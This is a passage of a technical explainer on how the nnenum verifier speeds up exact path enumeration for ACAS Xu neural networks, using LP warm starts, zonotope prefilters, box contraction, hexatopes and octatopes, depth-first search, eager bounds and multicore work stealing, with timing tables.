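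Bak and colleagues timed the three tests on all 180 ACAS Xu instances. The last column below is a tally of their full results.

| Test | LPs per neuron | Property 3, network 3-2 | Property 1, network 1-1 | Instances finished in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 2 (feasibility only) | 537 s | Timeout | 124 |
| Bounds | 2 | 226 s | 399 s | 131 |
| Sim | 1, or up to 2 if the witness's value is zero | 117 s | 166 s | 147 |

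All 90 instances of properties 3 and 4 finish under every test, so the differences in the last column come entirely from properties 1 and 2, which have larger input sets. Of the 45 instances of property 1, Copy finishes none, Bounds finishes three, and Sim finishes 14.

On property 1, the speedup from Bounds to Sim is larger than the LP count alone can explain. If all LPs took equally long, halving their number would make the program at most twice as fast. The program became 1.9 times as fast on property 3 but 2.4 times as fast on property 1. The LPs that Sim leaves out were probably slower, on average, than the ones it keeps, possibly because of where the solver begins its search.

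### Starting from the previous answer

The standard way to solve an LP is the simplex method. The constraints define a polytope, and because it is bounded here, at least one corner is optimal. The method starts at a corner, moves along edges to better ones, and stops when no edge leads to an improvement.

Written out, the problem is to maximize $w \cdot \alpha$ subject to $A\alpha \le b$. With $p$ variables, a corner $\alpha^*$ is a point where $p$ independent constraints hold with equality. The solver stores this list of tight constraints, which amounts to what the literature calls a basis. (The manual for GLPK, nnenum's LP solver, has the same idea in terms of variables: the solver fixes the "non-basic" variables at their active bounds and computes the "basic" ones from them.) If $A_T$ contains the rows of $A$ for the tight constraints, two conditions together make the corner optimal:

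- **Primal feasibility:** $A\alpha^* \le b$, so the corner satisfies all the constraints, including those that aren't tight.
- **Dual feasibility:** $w = A_T^{\top}\lambda$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$. The objective then pushes only against the tight constraints, and no move that respects them can improve it.

A warm start means beginning the next LP from the basis that was optimal for the last one. It helps when that basis still meets one of the two conditions. If only the objective changes, the first condition still holds because it doesn't contain $w$, so the ordinary (primal) simplex method can continue from the old corner. If the program adds a constraint and keeps the objective, the old corner may violate the new constraint. The second condition still holds, because the same $\lambda$ works with the new constraint left off the tight list. A variant called the dual simplex method starts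 from such a basis and moves until it reaches a corner that satisfies every constraint.

In path enumeration, moving to the next neuron usually changes only the objective, which is the row $r_n$, because $P$ changes only at a split. On a path with 19 splits, for instance, the other 281 of the 300 neurons add no constraints.

A split adds a constraint to each part and changes the objective, because the next LP is about a different neuron. One of the two parts still keeps a usable basis. If Sim has just found a maximum above zero, the corner where it occurs satisfies $x_n \ge 0$, so it is a legal starting point for the "on" part. It is illegal for the "off" part, and with a new objective the old basis will generally fail the second condition too. The solver can repair this by first using the dual method under the old objective to get back to a legal corner, and then switching to the new objective.

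Both cases appear at the first split of the four-neuron network. The LP there ends at $(1, 0)$. In region A, the solver next minimizes $h(x_1 + x_2)$ and reaches the answer at $(0.5, 0)$ in one move along the bottom edge. Region B adds $x_1 \le x_2$, which $(1, 0)$ violates. One step of the dual method can take the solver to $(1, 1)$, and one ordinary move then reaches the minimum at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

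The same network illustrates a possible reason why Bounds takes more than twice as long. At the last neuron in region A, the minimum is at $(0.5, 0)$ and the maximum is at $(1, 1)$, the opposite corner of a four-sided region. After finding one, the solver has to cross the whole region to find the other, and Bounds requires this at every neuron. This is only a guess about the measured factor of 2.4, since Bak and colleagues report times for whole runs but don't count simplex steps.

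Nor does their paper describe warm starts or measure what they contribute. It is still likely that nnenum benefits from them, for two reasons. One is that GLPK keeps the basis with the problem it is solving, so a program that modifies a problem and solves it again gets a warm start by default. (This can also go wrong. Programmers at COIN-OR, a collection of open-source optimization software, note in their interface to GLPK that a solve fails if the initial basis is invalid or singular. Their code then builds a fresh basis and tries again.)

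The other reason is Bak's earlier work. *HyLAA* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) presents a star-set tool for systems governed by linear differential equations. The tool is also a Python program built on GLPK, and the paper lists warm-started linear programming among its new features. *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs* (Bak and Duggirala, 2017) covers systems with outside inputs. It uses the LP result from each time step to start the next one, and describes this as one of the two optimizations that made it possible to analyze a system with more than 10,000 dimensions. However, those LPs gain variables and constraints with every time step, while the LPs in nnenum's exact analysis of an ACAS Xu network always have five variables, so the size of the benefit in one setting is little evidence of its size in the other.

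Warm starts are known to help in general. SAS's *The OPTLP Procedure*, the manual for another solver, recommends starting from the old optimal basis after the objective changes or a constraint is added. Gurobi's *Lpmod Examples* include a short program that solves a modified LP twice, once from the previous solution and once from scratch, and prints the number of iterations and the time for each. The same comparison on the LPs from a single ACAS Xu run would show how much of nnenum's speed comes from warm starts.

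### GLPK, Gurobi and time limits

GLPK is free, so anyone can repeat nnenum's experiments without a license. The usual alternative is Gurobi, a commercial solver. When Bak and colleagues compared nnenum with other tools in 2020, they noted that some of those tools used Gurobi and that it was likely faster than GLPK. They did not test nnenum with Gurobi.

Three years later, nnenum added the option to use Gurobi instead of GLPK, according to its team's description in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. The Gurobi license is optional. The report does not compare timings for the two solvers. It lists a Gurobi license for three of the other six entrants.

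The closest thing to a ranking of LP solvers is in *LP Solvers & Configuration*, from nnenum's sister tool NNV. NNV's developers call Gurobi significantly faster for large-scale problems and GLPK a good balance of speed and availability, and they use Gurobi for their competition entries. It is unclear how far this carries over to ACAS Xu, where each LP has only five variables and a few dozen constraints. With millions of such small LPs, the fixed overhead of calling the solver may matter as much as the quality of its search. Gurobi would probably make more difference on image networks, where each pixel that may change adds a variable. Whichever solver nnenum uses, it relies on the sign of the result, so the solver's numerical tolerances are a risk to soundness.

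GLPK can also limit the time it spends on a single LP. According to R Documentation's *Constants, Return and Status Codes of GLPK*, the limit is in milliseconds and its default is the largest integer the computer's standard format can hold. That is about 25 days, so in effect there is no limit unless the program sets one, and one LP that stalls could use up the whole ten minutes of an ACAS Xu instance. (The default method is the primal simplex, which happens to suit the common case of a new objective over old constraints.)

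A program that does set a time limit needs a rule for LPs that exceed it. In a sign test, it can safely treat the neuron as undecided and split. If the sign was in fact fixed, one of the two parts is empty or contains only points where the neuron's input is exactly zero. The parts still cover the same inputs, and each still matches the network exactly, so the split only adds unnecessary work. If the LP that checks against the unsafe set at the end of a path doesn't finish, the program has no such fallback and can't call the network safe.

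Some methods find a neuron's bounds without an LP solver. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) stores a set by its corners, evaluates the neuron's input at each one, and takes the smallest and largest values. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, which is manageable, but one with 784 inputs has $2^{784}$, and cuts can add more. *NNV* estimates each neuron's range from the separate ranges of the variables $\alpha_i$, ignoring the constraints that link them, which takes less computation but is less exact. This estimate is often enough to determine the sign of a neuron's input, and nnenum runs a similar test with zonotopes before it solves any LP.

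## How do zonotopes rule out splits without a linear program?

Most of the linear programs (LPs) in an exact run only confirm that a neuron does not split the set. *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) counts them on seven ACAS Xu instances. For property 3 on network 1-6, an analysis that uses LPs for every sign test solved 91,762 of them. Only 1,886 concerned a neuron whose input could be both positive and negative within the set. The other 98% proved that a neuron was either on or off throughout the set. A prefilter is a quick test that can prove this without an LP, so the program needs the LP solver only when the test fails.

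### A zonotope around the star set

nnenum's prefilter is a zonotope that contains the star set and goes through the network with it. In the 2020 paper, Bak and colleagues add this zonotope to each state on the waiting list and update it as follows:

- **At the start**, the input set is usually a box, which is already a zonotope, so the two sets are equal. If the input set is some other polytope, the program solves LPs to find the smallest box around it.
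- **At an affine step or a projection to zero**, the program applies the same map to both sets.
- **At a split**, the star set gains a constraint, and the zonotope stays as it is.

To test neuron $n$, the program applies the closed form for zonotopes to the $n$-th row of the generator matrix, with entries $r_{ni}$. The neuron's input lies between $c_n - \sum_i |r_{ni}|$ and $c_n + \sum_i |r_{ni}|$, and for ACAS Xu each sum has only five terms. If this range stays on one side of zero, the program knows the neuron's state without solving an LP. If zero lies strictly inside the range, the program solves LPs over the star set. Bak and colleagues call the method Zono-Bounds when it computes both bounds, and Zono-Sim when it uses the witness point from Sim so that one LP is usually enough.

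Leaving the zonotope unchanged at a split is sound because the added constraint can only remove points from the star set. If the zonotope contained the star set before the split, it also contains both parts afterward. The neuron's true range therefore lies within the range computed from the zonotope, so if the computed range has no negative values, the true range has none either.

The reverse doesn't hold. A negative value somewhere in the zonotope may belong to a point outside the star set, so the zonotope can rule a split out but can't prove that one is necessary. (Bak's slides from 2020 and 2021 speak of using zonotopes to prove that branching is possible, presumably a slip for "impossible".)

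Because the zonotope ignores the constraints, it fits loosely, and the fit gets worse with every split. On property 2 with network 4-2, for instance, the average path covers 1/484,555 of the input box, but each path's zonotope is still the image of the whole box.

The four-neuron network has an example of this in region B, the part of the input box where $x_1 \le x_2$. The last neuron there receives $h(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with $h = \sqrt2/2$. Over the whole box, $x_1 \in [0.5, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 2]$, this input ranges from $-0.354$ to $1.414$, so the zonotope bounds don't determine its sign. But the lowest value occurs at $(0.5, 0)$, which is outside region B. nnenum has to solve an LP to find that the minimum over region B is 0.

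The prefilter does better at three other tests. The second neuron of layer one receives at least $0.354$ everywhere in the box, so it is on in both regions. The first neuron of layer two receives exactly 0 in region B, and the zonotope gives the range $[0, 0]$. The prefilter reduces the number of LPs needed for this network from nine with Sim alone to five.

### One center and one matrix for both sets

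A zonotope would fit better if the program could shrink it after a split. For this, Bak and colleagues use a slightly different form, the offset zonotope, which replaces the box $[-1,1]^p$ with an arbitrary one:

$$Z = \{\,c + G\alpha \;:\; l_i \le \alpha_i \le u_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, p\,\}.$$

This describes no new shapes, because moving and stretching $[-1,1]^p$ can produce any box. The range of a neuron's input is still a simple sum. Its lower end is

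$$c_n + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \min(r_{ni}\,l_i,\; r_{ni}\,u_i),$$

and the upper end has max in place of min.

The new form lets the zonotope and the star set share their center $c$ and generator matrix $G$, so the program stores one copy of each and does each matrix multiplication once. Both sets can start with $c = 0$ and $G$ equal to the identity matrix, with the input box as the zonotope's domain. Affine steps and projections then change $c$ and $G$ in the same way for both sets, while splits change only the star set's polytope $P$ and the zonotope's box. For an ACAS Xu network, the zonotope adds ten numbers to a state (five lower and five upper bounds), compared with 300 for the center and generators of a hidden layer.

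Sharing $c$ and $G$ also ensures that the zonotope contains the star set at every layer, as long as the box contains $P$. Domain contraction can therefore shrink the zonotope soundly after a split by raising the lower bounds $l_i$ and reducing the upper bounds $u_i$ without cutting off any point of $P$.

### Contraction with a single loop

The cheapest version, Contract-Simple, looks only at the constraint that the split has just added. Written as a condition on $\alpha$, that constraint has the form $f \cdot \alpha \le g$. For the "off" part, $f = r_n$ and $g = -c_n$. For the "on" part, both signs are reversed. The task is to find the smallest box around the points of the old box that satisfy the constraint:

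1. Find the corner $v^*$ of the box where $f \cdot \alpha$ is smallest. Its $i$-th coordinate is $l_i$ if $f_i \ge 0$ and $u_i$ otherwise.
2. If $f \cdot v^* > g$, no point of the box satisfies the constraint, and the intersection is empty. Otherwise, compute the slack $s = g - f \cdot v^*$.
3. For each input $i$ with $f_i \ne 0$, hold the other coordinates at $v^*$ and move the $i$-th one until the constraint holds with equality. This happens at $q_i = v^*_i + s/f_i$.
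4. If $f_i > 0$ and $q_i < u_i$, reduce $u_i$ to $q_i$. If $f_i < 0$ and $q_i > l_i$, raise $l_i$ to $q_i$.

The other coordinates stay at $v^*$ because that leaves the most room for the one that moves. If the constraint fails beyond $q_i$ even there, it fails beyond $q_i$ everywhere in the box. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, since the loop only ever moves the bounds that $v^*$ doesn't use. (In exact enumeration, the empty case in step 2 should never come up. The program splits a set only when both parts contain points, and the box contains both.)

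In region B, the new constraint is $h\alpha_1 - h\alpha_2 \le 0$. Its left-hand side is smallest at the corner $(0.5, 2)$, where it equals $-1.061$, so the slack is $1.061$. For $x_1$, the loop computes a candidate upper bound of $0.5 + 1.061/0.707 = 2$, which is above the current upper bound of 1, so nothing changes. For $x_2$, it computes a candidate lower bound of $2 - 1.061/0.707 = 0.5$, which is above the current lower bound of 0, so the lower bound rises to 0.5.

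In region B, the last neuron's range over the smaller box is $[0, 1.414]$. This range contains no negative values, so the program no longer needs an LP to determine that the neuron is on.

In region A, where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the same loop reduces the upper bound of $x_2$ from 2 to 1. This doesn't rule out a split at the first neuron of layer two, which receives $h(x_1 - x_2)$. Its true minimum in A is 0, but the box still contains the point $(0.5, 1)$, where the value is $-0.354$. The box can't shrink any further, because region A reaches all four of its sides. No box can express the condition $x_1 \ge x_2$, so the program still solves an LP for this neuron. Contraction reduces the network's total from five LPs to four.

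The formula for $q_i$ also shows when contraction can work at all. An input's bound moves only if

$$|f_i|\,(u_i - l_i) > s,$$

that is, if this input alone can change the neuron's value by more than the slack. Suppose a cut goes through the middle of the neuron's range over the box. The slack is then half the length of the range on either side, and at most one input can account for more than half. With five inputs, one of them may well dominate. With hundreds of pixels that each contribute a little, such a cut would leave the box unchanged.

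### Contraction with linear programs

Contract-Simple uses one constraint at a time, so it can miss bounds that follow only from several constraints together. Take the square where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, and add the constraints $\alpha_2 \le \alpha_1 + 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 \le 1.25 - \alpha_1$. Contract-Simple changes nothing, because each constraint alone still allows part of the square's top edge: the first allows $\alpha_1 \ge 0.5$ and the second allows $\alpha_1 \le 0.25$. But no point on that edge satisfies both constraints. The highest point that does is $(0.375, 0.875)$, so the upper bound on $\alpha_2$ could drop to 0.875.

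After each split, Contract-LP minimizes and maximizes every $\alpha_i$ over the whole polytope $P$ to get the bounds of the smallest possible box. This takes two LPs per input for each part of the split, or ten for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For an image with 784 pixels that may all change, it would take 1,568. Solving these LPs saves time only if the smaller box later settles enough neurons that would otherwise need LPs of their own.

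Bak's 2021 seminar slides for the Stony Brook AI Institute list the single loop and this "old LP" method, along with two ways to solve fewer LPs.

One is to store a witness for each bound of the box, meaning a point of $P$ where the bound is reached. When a split adds a constraint, the program checks whether each witness still satisfies it. If a witness does, its bound can't have moved and needs no LP. Otherwise, one LP finds the new bound and a new witness. In region B, suppose the witnesses are $(0.5, 2)$ for the lower bound of $x_1$, $(1, 2)$ for both upper bounds and $(0.5, 0)$ for the lower bound of $x_2$. The constraint $x_1 \le x_2$ excludes only the last of these, so the program solves one LP, while Contract-LP would solve four. With other witnesses, such as $(1, 0)$ for the upper bound of $x_1$, the program would also solve an LP for a bound that hasn't moved.

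The other method, "new LP", first optimizes in several directions at once to check whether any bounds have changed. The natural way to do this is to maximize the sum of all the $\alpha_i$. If the result equals the sum of the old upper bounds, a single point reaches all of them, so one LP confirms them all. A smaller result doesn't prove that a bound has changed, since different points may still reach the different bounds. In region B, the largest value of $x_1 + x_2$ is 3, reached at $(1, 2)$, which confirms both upper bounds. The smallest value is 1, while the old lower bounds add up to 0.5, so at least one lower bound may have moved and further checks are needed. In the best case, two LPs replace ten on an ACAS Xu network.

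### What the zonotopes saved

Bak and colleagues timed these steps on the 180 ACAS Xu instances, adding them one at a time. Between the prefilter and contraction, they also added "eager bounds", which computes the bounds for a whole layer at once, so the effect of contraction is the difference between its row and the third row of the table below. The last column is a tally of their full results.

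| Configuration | Property 3, network 3-2 | Property 1, network 1-1 | Instances finished in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim, no zonotope | 117 s | 166 s | 147 |
| Zono-Sim | 53 s | 159 s | 147 |
| Zono-Sim with eager bounds | 40 s | 129 s | 152 |
| The same with Contract-LP | 59 s | 65 s | 157 |
| The same with Contract-Simple | 36 s | 50 s | 166 |

The prefilter more than halves the time for the property 3 instance but barely changes the time for the property 1 instance, while contraction does the opposite. Like Zono-Sim, Zono-Bounds helps more on the property 3 instance, where it takes 93 seconds rather than the 226 for plain Bounds, than on the property 1 instance, where it takes 359 rather than 399.

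Bak and colleagues attribute the prefilter's weak results on hard instances to the zonotope's loose fit. If the zonotope's range nearly always contains zero, Zono-Sim solves almost the same LPs as Sim. This probably happens on property 1 because its input box is much larger than that of property 3. On property 3, many neurons keep the same sign over the whole box, and a zonotope that ignores every split can still prove it. On property 1, most neurons can presumably take either sign, and their signs become fixed only after several splits, which an uncontracted zonotope ignores.

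Contraction helps there because it shrinks the box as splits accumulate. On property 3, it has less room to help. Network 1-1, for example, takes 58 seconds with Contract-Simple, the same as without contraction, and 103 seconds with Contract-LP.

The prefilter looks even weaker when judged by the number of instances finished. Zono-Sim finishes the same 147 instances as Sim, since the ones it speeds up most were already finishing in time. The extra bookkeeping slowed a few hard instances, such as property 2 on network 1-6, which went from 517 to 579 seconds. Contract-Simple adds 14 instances to the 152 that finish with eager bounds, 12 of them from property 1. So the prefilter saves a lot of time on small input sets, but it needs contraction to finish more instances in time.

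Going by the rounded times, Contract-Simple was at least as fast as Contract-LP on all 180 instances, so the tighter boxes from Contract-LP never saved more time than the extra LPs took. This comparison covers only these two methods, and only on networks with five inputs. Bak's slides give no times for witnesses or "new LP", either of which might come closer to the speed of the single loop.

Zonotope prefilters are useful outside nnenum's exact mode too. The page for nnenum's code notes that the 2020 optimizations also benefit its approximate analysis, which needs bounds for the same neurons. The star-set method of Tran and colleagues, the basis of NNV, gained a zonotope prefilter in 2021. Link (2025), in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, describes its purpose there as fast estimates of a star set's bounds, for exact and approximate analysis alike.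 Link also warns against crediting the prefilter with the method's whole advantage over Reluplex, because the method was already faster without it. (Tran and colleagues had reported a factor of 19 in 2019, running on several cores.)

### Hexatopes and octatopes

A box limits each input separately, so it couldn't express $x_1 \ge x_2$ in region A. Verifiers that divide the input box to get tighter bounds face a similar restriction if they always cut along a single input. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) allows cuts along any flat boundary, which can involve several inputs at once. In the hexatope paper, Bak and colleagues keep the prefilter but replace its box with a more flexible shape.

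They propose two shapes between the zonotope and the star set. Both are affine images $\{c + G\alpha\}$ as before, and they differ in the constraints they permit on $\alpha$:

- A **hexatope** permits difference constraints, $\alpha_i - \alpha_j \le b$.
- An **octatope** permits sums as well, $\pm\alpha_i \pm \alpha_j \le b$.

Hexatopes and octatopes can also limit a single variable, so they include all zonotopes. A hexatope represents region A exactly, because $x_2 - x_1 \le 0$ is a difference constraint. The first neuron of layer two therefore no longer needs an LP, and the number of LPs for the four-neuron network drops to three. The later cut along $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ involves a sum, so representing it exactly requires an octatope. Cuts in a trained network have arbitrary coefficients and usually involve all the inputs, so in practice both shapes only approximate them, though more closely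 than a box does.

The reason for choosing these constraints is that optimizing over them amounts to a shipping problem known as minimum-cost flow. Suppose we want the largest value of $w \cdot \alpha$ under difference constraints $\alpha_i - \alpha_j \le b_{ij}$. Multiply each constraint by some amount $t_{ij} \ge 0$ and add them all up:

$$\sum t_{ij}\,(\alpha_i - \alpha_j) \;\le\; \sum t_{ij}\,b_{ij}.$$

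We can think of $t_{ij}$ as the quantity of goods shipped from node $j$ to node $i$, at a price of $b_{ij}$ per unit. If every node $i$ receives $w_i$ more than it sends out, the left-hand side equals $w \cdot \alpha$, and the total price on the right is an upper bound on it. The cheapest way to meet all the demands gives the lowest such bound, which equals the maximum of $w \cdot \alpha$ by linear programming duality. An extra node representing the constant 0 handles limits on single variables.

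For the neuron in region A, we need the maximum of $x_2 - x_1$, which we find by sending one unit from node 1 to node 2 along the route with the lower total weight. The direct route uses the constraint $x_2 - x_1 \le 0$ and has weight 0. The route through the extra node uses the box limits $x_1 \ge 0.5$ and $x_2 \le 1$, and has weight $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$. The direct route therefore gives the correct maximum of 0. A zonotope has only the route through the extra node, which is why its lowest value for the neuron was $-0.5h \approx -0.354$.

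For octatopes, the program first replaces each variable with two, one for $\alpha_i$ and one for $-\alpha_i$. This turns sums into differences, so the same method works on a network with about twice as many nodes.

As prefilters, the new shapes do what their designers hoped. For property 3 on network 1-6, Bak and colleagues report these numbers of LPs, with the totals added here:

| Prefilter | LPs for sign tests | LPs for contraction | Total |
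|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, no contraction | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

Any prefilter would leave 1,886 of the sign-test LPs to solve. Beyond those, the contracted zonotope leaves 1,496 unnecessary LPs and the octatope leaves 685. Most of that reduction comes from switching to hexatopes.

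The extra LPs needed for contraction cancel out this benefit. These runs contracted with LPs, using witnesses, and on all seven instances the octatope needed more LPs in total than an analysis with no prefilter. Even for the plain zonotope, contraction added more LPs than it removed on all seven. This fits the 2020 timings, where Contract-LP slowed down verification of property 3 on network 3-2. Contraction can still be useful, because Contract-Simple gets much of its benefit without solving any LPs.

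Witnesses seem to have saved little here. The contraction counts for the three shapes are very close to a ratio of 1:3:9 on every instance. Five inputs have ten upper and lower bounds, a hexatope adds 20 differences to make 30 constraints, and the ten variables of the converted octatope form 90 ordered pairs. We would expect this ratio if the program solved a new LP for almost every constraint after almost every split.

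The shipping formulation was also slow in practice. A textbook that Bak and colleagues cite says the network simplex method, a standard algorithm for minimum-cost flow, is 200 to 300 times as fast as the ordinary simplex method. They tried an implementation from networkx, a Python library, on property 4 with network 2-7. It took about 1.9 milliseconds per problem and failed on 0.65% of them because of numerical errors. Gurobi solved the same problems as ordinary LPs in 0.17 milliseconds each and never failed. For the run's 38,748 problems, that comes to about 74 seconds with networkx and 7 with Gurobi. In 2020, nnenum had finished the whole instance in about one second. Their earlier conference paper, *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks*, has the same measurements and conclusion, that an overall speedup would require better contraction algorithms and flow solvers.

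Sim tracks only one witness point, so it always needs an LP to confirm a split. Bak and colleagues suggest tracking more, since two witnesses with opposite signs at a neuron would prove the split without an LP. This might avoid some of the LPs that no prefilter can remove.

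## In what order are paths explored, and how is the work divided among cores?

Faster sign tests shorten every step, but the running time also depends on the order of the steps. nnenum can take states off its waiting list in any order and still reach the correct verdict. The order hardly matters for a safe network, because the program has to finish every path, but for an unsafe network a good order can lead to the first violation early and avoid most of the work.

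### Depth-first and breadth-first search

The splits form a tree whose root is the whole input set, and each path ends in a leaf at the output. Breadth-first search always takes the state that has covered the least of the network, so all the sets advance together. Depth-first search takes the state that is furthest along, so one set reaches the output before the search returns to the others. The original star-set procedure by Tran and colleagues works layer by layer, which is close to breadth-first. Model checkers, which verify finite-state systems, more often search depth-first, and Bak and colleagues tested whether that also suits neural networks.

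In the earlier four-neuron network, with $y_2 \ge 1$ as the unsafe set, all the violations are in region B, where $x_1 \le x_2$. The full enumeration takes ten calls to `step`, three of which are checks at the output. Breadth-first search makes the other seven calls first, so it finds a violation on the eighth call at the earliest. Depth-first search follows one region all the way to the output. It finds a violation on the fifth call if it starts with B, but needs all ten calls if it starts with A, because it has to finish both of A's paths first.

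After a split, the two parts are equally far along, so the depth-first rule alone doesn't determine which to explore first. The published pseudocode adds the "on" part to the list last, so if the list works as a stack, that part is explored first. In this example, the "on" part is region A, which is the unlucky choice.

Bak and colleagues ran both search orders on the 180 ACAS Xu instances, using Copy, the slowest of their sign tests. Within ten minutes, breadth-first search finished 90 instances, which were all the instances of properties 3 and 4. In the same time, depth-first search finished those 90 and 34 unsafe instances of property 2, for a total of 124 (about 120 in their summary).

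| Instance | Verdict | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 2-2 | Unsafe | Timeout | 0.7 s |
| Property 2, network 2-7 | Unsafe | Timeout | 506 s |
| Property 2, network 2-9 | Unsafe | Timeout | Timeout |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | Unsafe | 8 s | 0.7 s |
| Property 3, network 1-1 | Safe | 561 s | 526 s |
| Property 3, network 1-3 | Safe | 143 s | 147 s |

Starting Python takes about 0.6 of the 0.7 seconds, so the search itself on network 2-2 took roughly a tenth of a second. On safe instances, the two orders take nearly the same time. Depth-first search takes 78 minutes in total on the 84 safe instances of properties 3 and 4, and breadth-first search takes 80.

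The table also shows that depth-first search can be slow to find a violation. Five of the 39 unsafe instances of property 2 still timed out in this test. Paths visited one after another share most of their splits, so they are neighbors in the input space. The program therefore works through one region of the input box before moving to the next, and it can run for minutes without finding a violation if the unsafe inputs are in a different region.

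Depth-first search also needs much less memory than breadth-first search. Its waiting list holds the current set and at most one postponed set for each split along the current path, or at most 301 sets for an ACAS Xu network. Breadth-first search has to hold one set for every path just before the first output check. Property 2 on network 4-2 has 484,555 paths, and each set's center and generator matrix contain 300 numbers in total. At eight bytes per number, these take up about 1.2 gigabytes, excluding the polytopes. Property 7 has hundreds of millions of paths, and breadth-first search would need 240 gigabytes for every 100 million of them, far more than the test laptop's 32 gigabytes.

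### Late splits and early bounds

nnenum delays each split until the set reaches a neuron whose sign is still undecided. The alternative would be to cut along every undecided neuron as soon as the layer's inputs are known, but most of the resulting pieces could be empty. With five inputs and 20 undecided neurons, for instance, the limit on how many pieces flat boundaries can cut out of a space is 21,700, while the neurons have 1,048,576 sign patterns. By waiting, the program never creates the empty ones.

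This can fairly be called "lazy splitting", though the developers don't use that term. Bak and colleagues use such labels only for the bounds, which they call "Eager" or "Noneager", and the code's page, *nnenum*, uses the phrase "ReLU case splitting". The nearest established term is "splitting on demand", the name of the framework behind Reluplex. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that Reluplex first looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs the ReLUs that those values violate. It splits a neuron only after repairing it too often. Reluplex may therefore never split a neuron whose sign is undecided, whereas nnenum's exact mode can only postpone the split.

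Bounds, by contrast, are worth computing early. The affine step produces the inputs to all the neurons of a layer at once. Applying the ReLU to one neuron changes only that neuron's coordinate, so the formulas for the others in the layer stay the same. A split can only shrink the polytope $P$, so each neuron's lower bound can only rise and its upper bound can only fall. A neuron that is on for the whole parent set is therefore on in both children and in all of their descendants within the layer.

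With eager bounds, the program tests the sign of every neuron in the layer right after the affine step and stores the results with the state. When it splits the set at neuron $n$, it repeats the test in both children, but only for later neurons that are still undecided.

In layer one of the four-neuron network, the second neuron receives at least $0.354$ over the whole box. Eager computation finds this once, before the split. Without it, the program would test the neuron twice, once in region A and once in region B. This reduces the number of sign tests for the whole network from seven to six. (The saving here is tiny, because the zonotope prefilter settles this neuron without a linear program anyway.)

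The saving grows with the number of splits before a neuron. If three earlier neurons in the layer each split every set, eight sets reach the neuron.

| The neuron's sign | Tests with eager bounds | Tests without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the parent set | 1 | 8 |
| Fixed in both halves after the first split | 3 | 8 |
| Undecided in all eight sets | 15 | 8 |

In general, if $L$ sets reach the neuron, the program makes $L$ tests without eager bounds and between 1 and $2L - 1$ with them. With eager bounds, the program also has to store the lower and upper bounds and copy them at every split. For 50 neurons, they add 100 numbers to a state that already stores 300 for its center and generators.

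Bak and colleagues settled the question by measuring run times. As the timings for the zonotope steps showed, eager bounds saved about a quarter of the time on property 3 with network 3-2 and about a fifth on property 1 with network 1-1. They saved more on some of the harder instances, such as property 1 with network 4-4, where the time fell from 584 to 365 seconds. The five extra instances that finished in time were all from property 1. Going by the rounded times, none of the 180 instances became slower, so the unfavorable case in the last row of the table can't be typical for these networks.

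### Sharing paths among threads

A state on the waiting list contains everything the program needs to continue from it. After a split, the work on one set never requires information from the other, so different processor cores can handle them. Programmers call such problems "embarrassingly parallel", and Drammis and colleagues use the phrase for their own method of listing a network's linear regions. In their experiments, the running time grew in proportion to the number of regions.

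The hard part is dividing the work evenly, because one half of a split may lead to three paths and the other to 100,000, and the program can't determine this in advance. Drammis and colleagues assume that the first layer alone produces far more regions than there are processors, which makes an even division easier, but path enumeration on a small input set may not produce that many. It also starts from a single state, so only one thread has work at first, and it takes at least six rounds of splits to produce enough sets for 48 cores.

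nnenum redistributes the work as it goes, with a scheme that Bak and colleagues call work stealing:

1. Each thread keeps its own waiting list and runs the ordinary loop on it.
2. From time to time, the threads record the lengths of their lists in a shared data structure.
3. If the record shows that some thread has run out of work, the others move some of their states to a shared queue, from which the idle thread can continue.

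Although this is called "stealing", the busy threads give the work away. Threads rarely have to wait for each other, because each one usually touches only its own list.

The published description leaves open which states to give away, but the choice probably matters too. In a depth-first list, the oldest states are closest to the start of the network and tend to have the most paths left to explore. Giving those away would keep an idle thread busy for longer than giving away a state one neuron from the output.

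The earlier correctness argument holds because the threads process the same sets, only in a different order. A "safe" verdict still requires every list and the shared queue to be empty.

### From 655 seconds to 15

To measure how well this scales, Bak and colleagues chose property 2 on network 4-2 because it takes long enough for the computation to dominate. This instance is safe, so the program has to enumerate all 484,555 paths. In an earlier evaluation, every tool tested on it ran out of memory or failed to finish in 55 minutes.

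A single thread on the laptop took 655 seconds to enumerate the paths, or about 740 per second. The same enumeration took about 15 seconds, or roughly 32,000 paths per second, on all 48 physical cores of a rented Amazon server with two Intel Xeon Platinum processors and 384 gigabytes of memory.

The 44-fold drop from 655 to 15 overstates the effect of the extra cores, because the server was also the faster machine. On each machine separately, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until every physical core was in use. Even then, the program spent about 90% of its computing time in `step` and only the rest managing shared data, so more cores would probably have reduced the time further.

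Hyperthreading, which lets one physical core run two threads at once, added little. It makes the laptop's six cores appear to the operating system as 12, but the two threads on each core share its arithmetic units. A program that does arithmetic nearly all the time leaves few of those units idle for a second thread.

Bak and colleagues ran all 180 instances on the laptop, both with one thread and with 12. On every safe instance that one thread finished in more than 100 seconds but within the time limit, 12 threads were between 4.4 and 5.1 times as fast, which is close to what six physical cores could deliver. One thread finished 166 instances, and 12 threads finished all 180. The slowest instance with 12 threads, property 1 on network 4-6, took 408 seconds.

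### Erratic times on unsafe instances

The unsafe instances don't follow this pattern. The last column below is calculated from the rounded times, so it is only approximate for the shortest runs.

| Property 2 instance | Verdict | One thread | 12 threads | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
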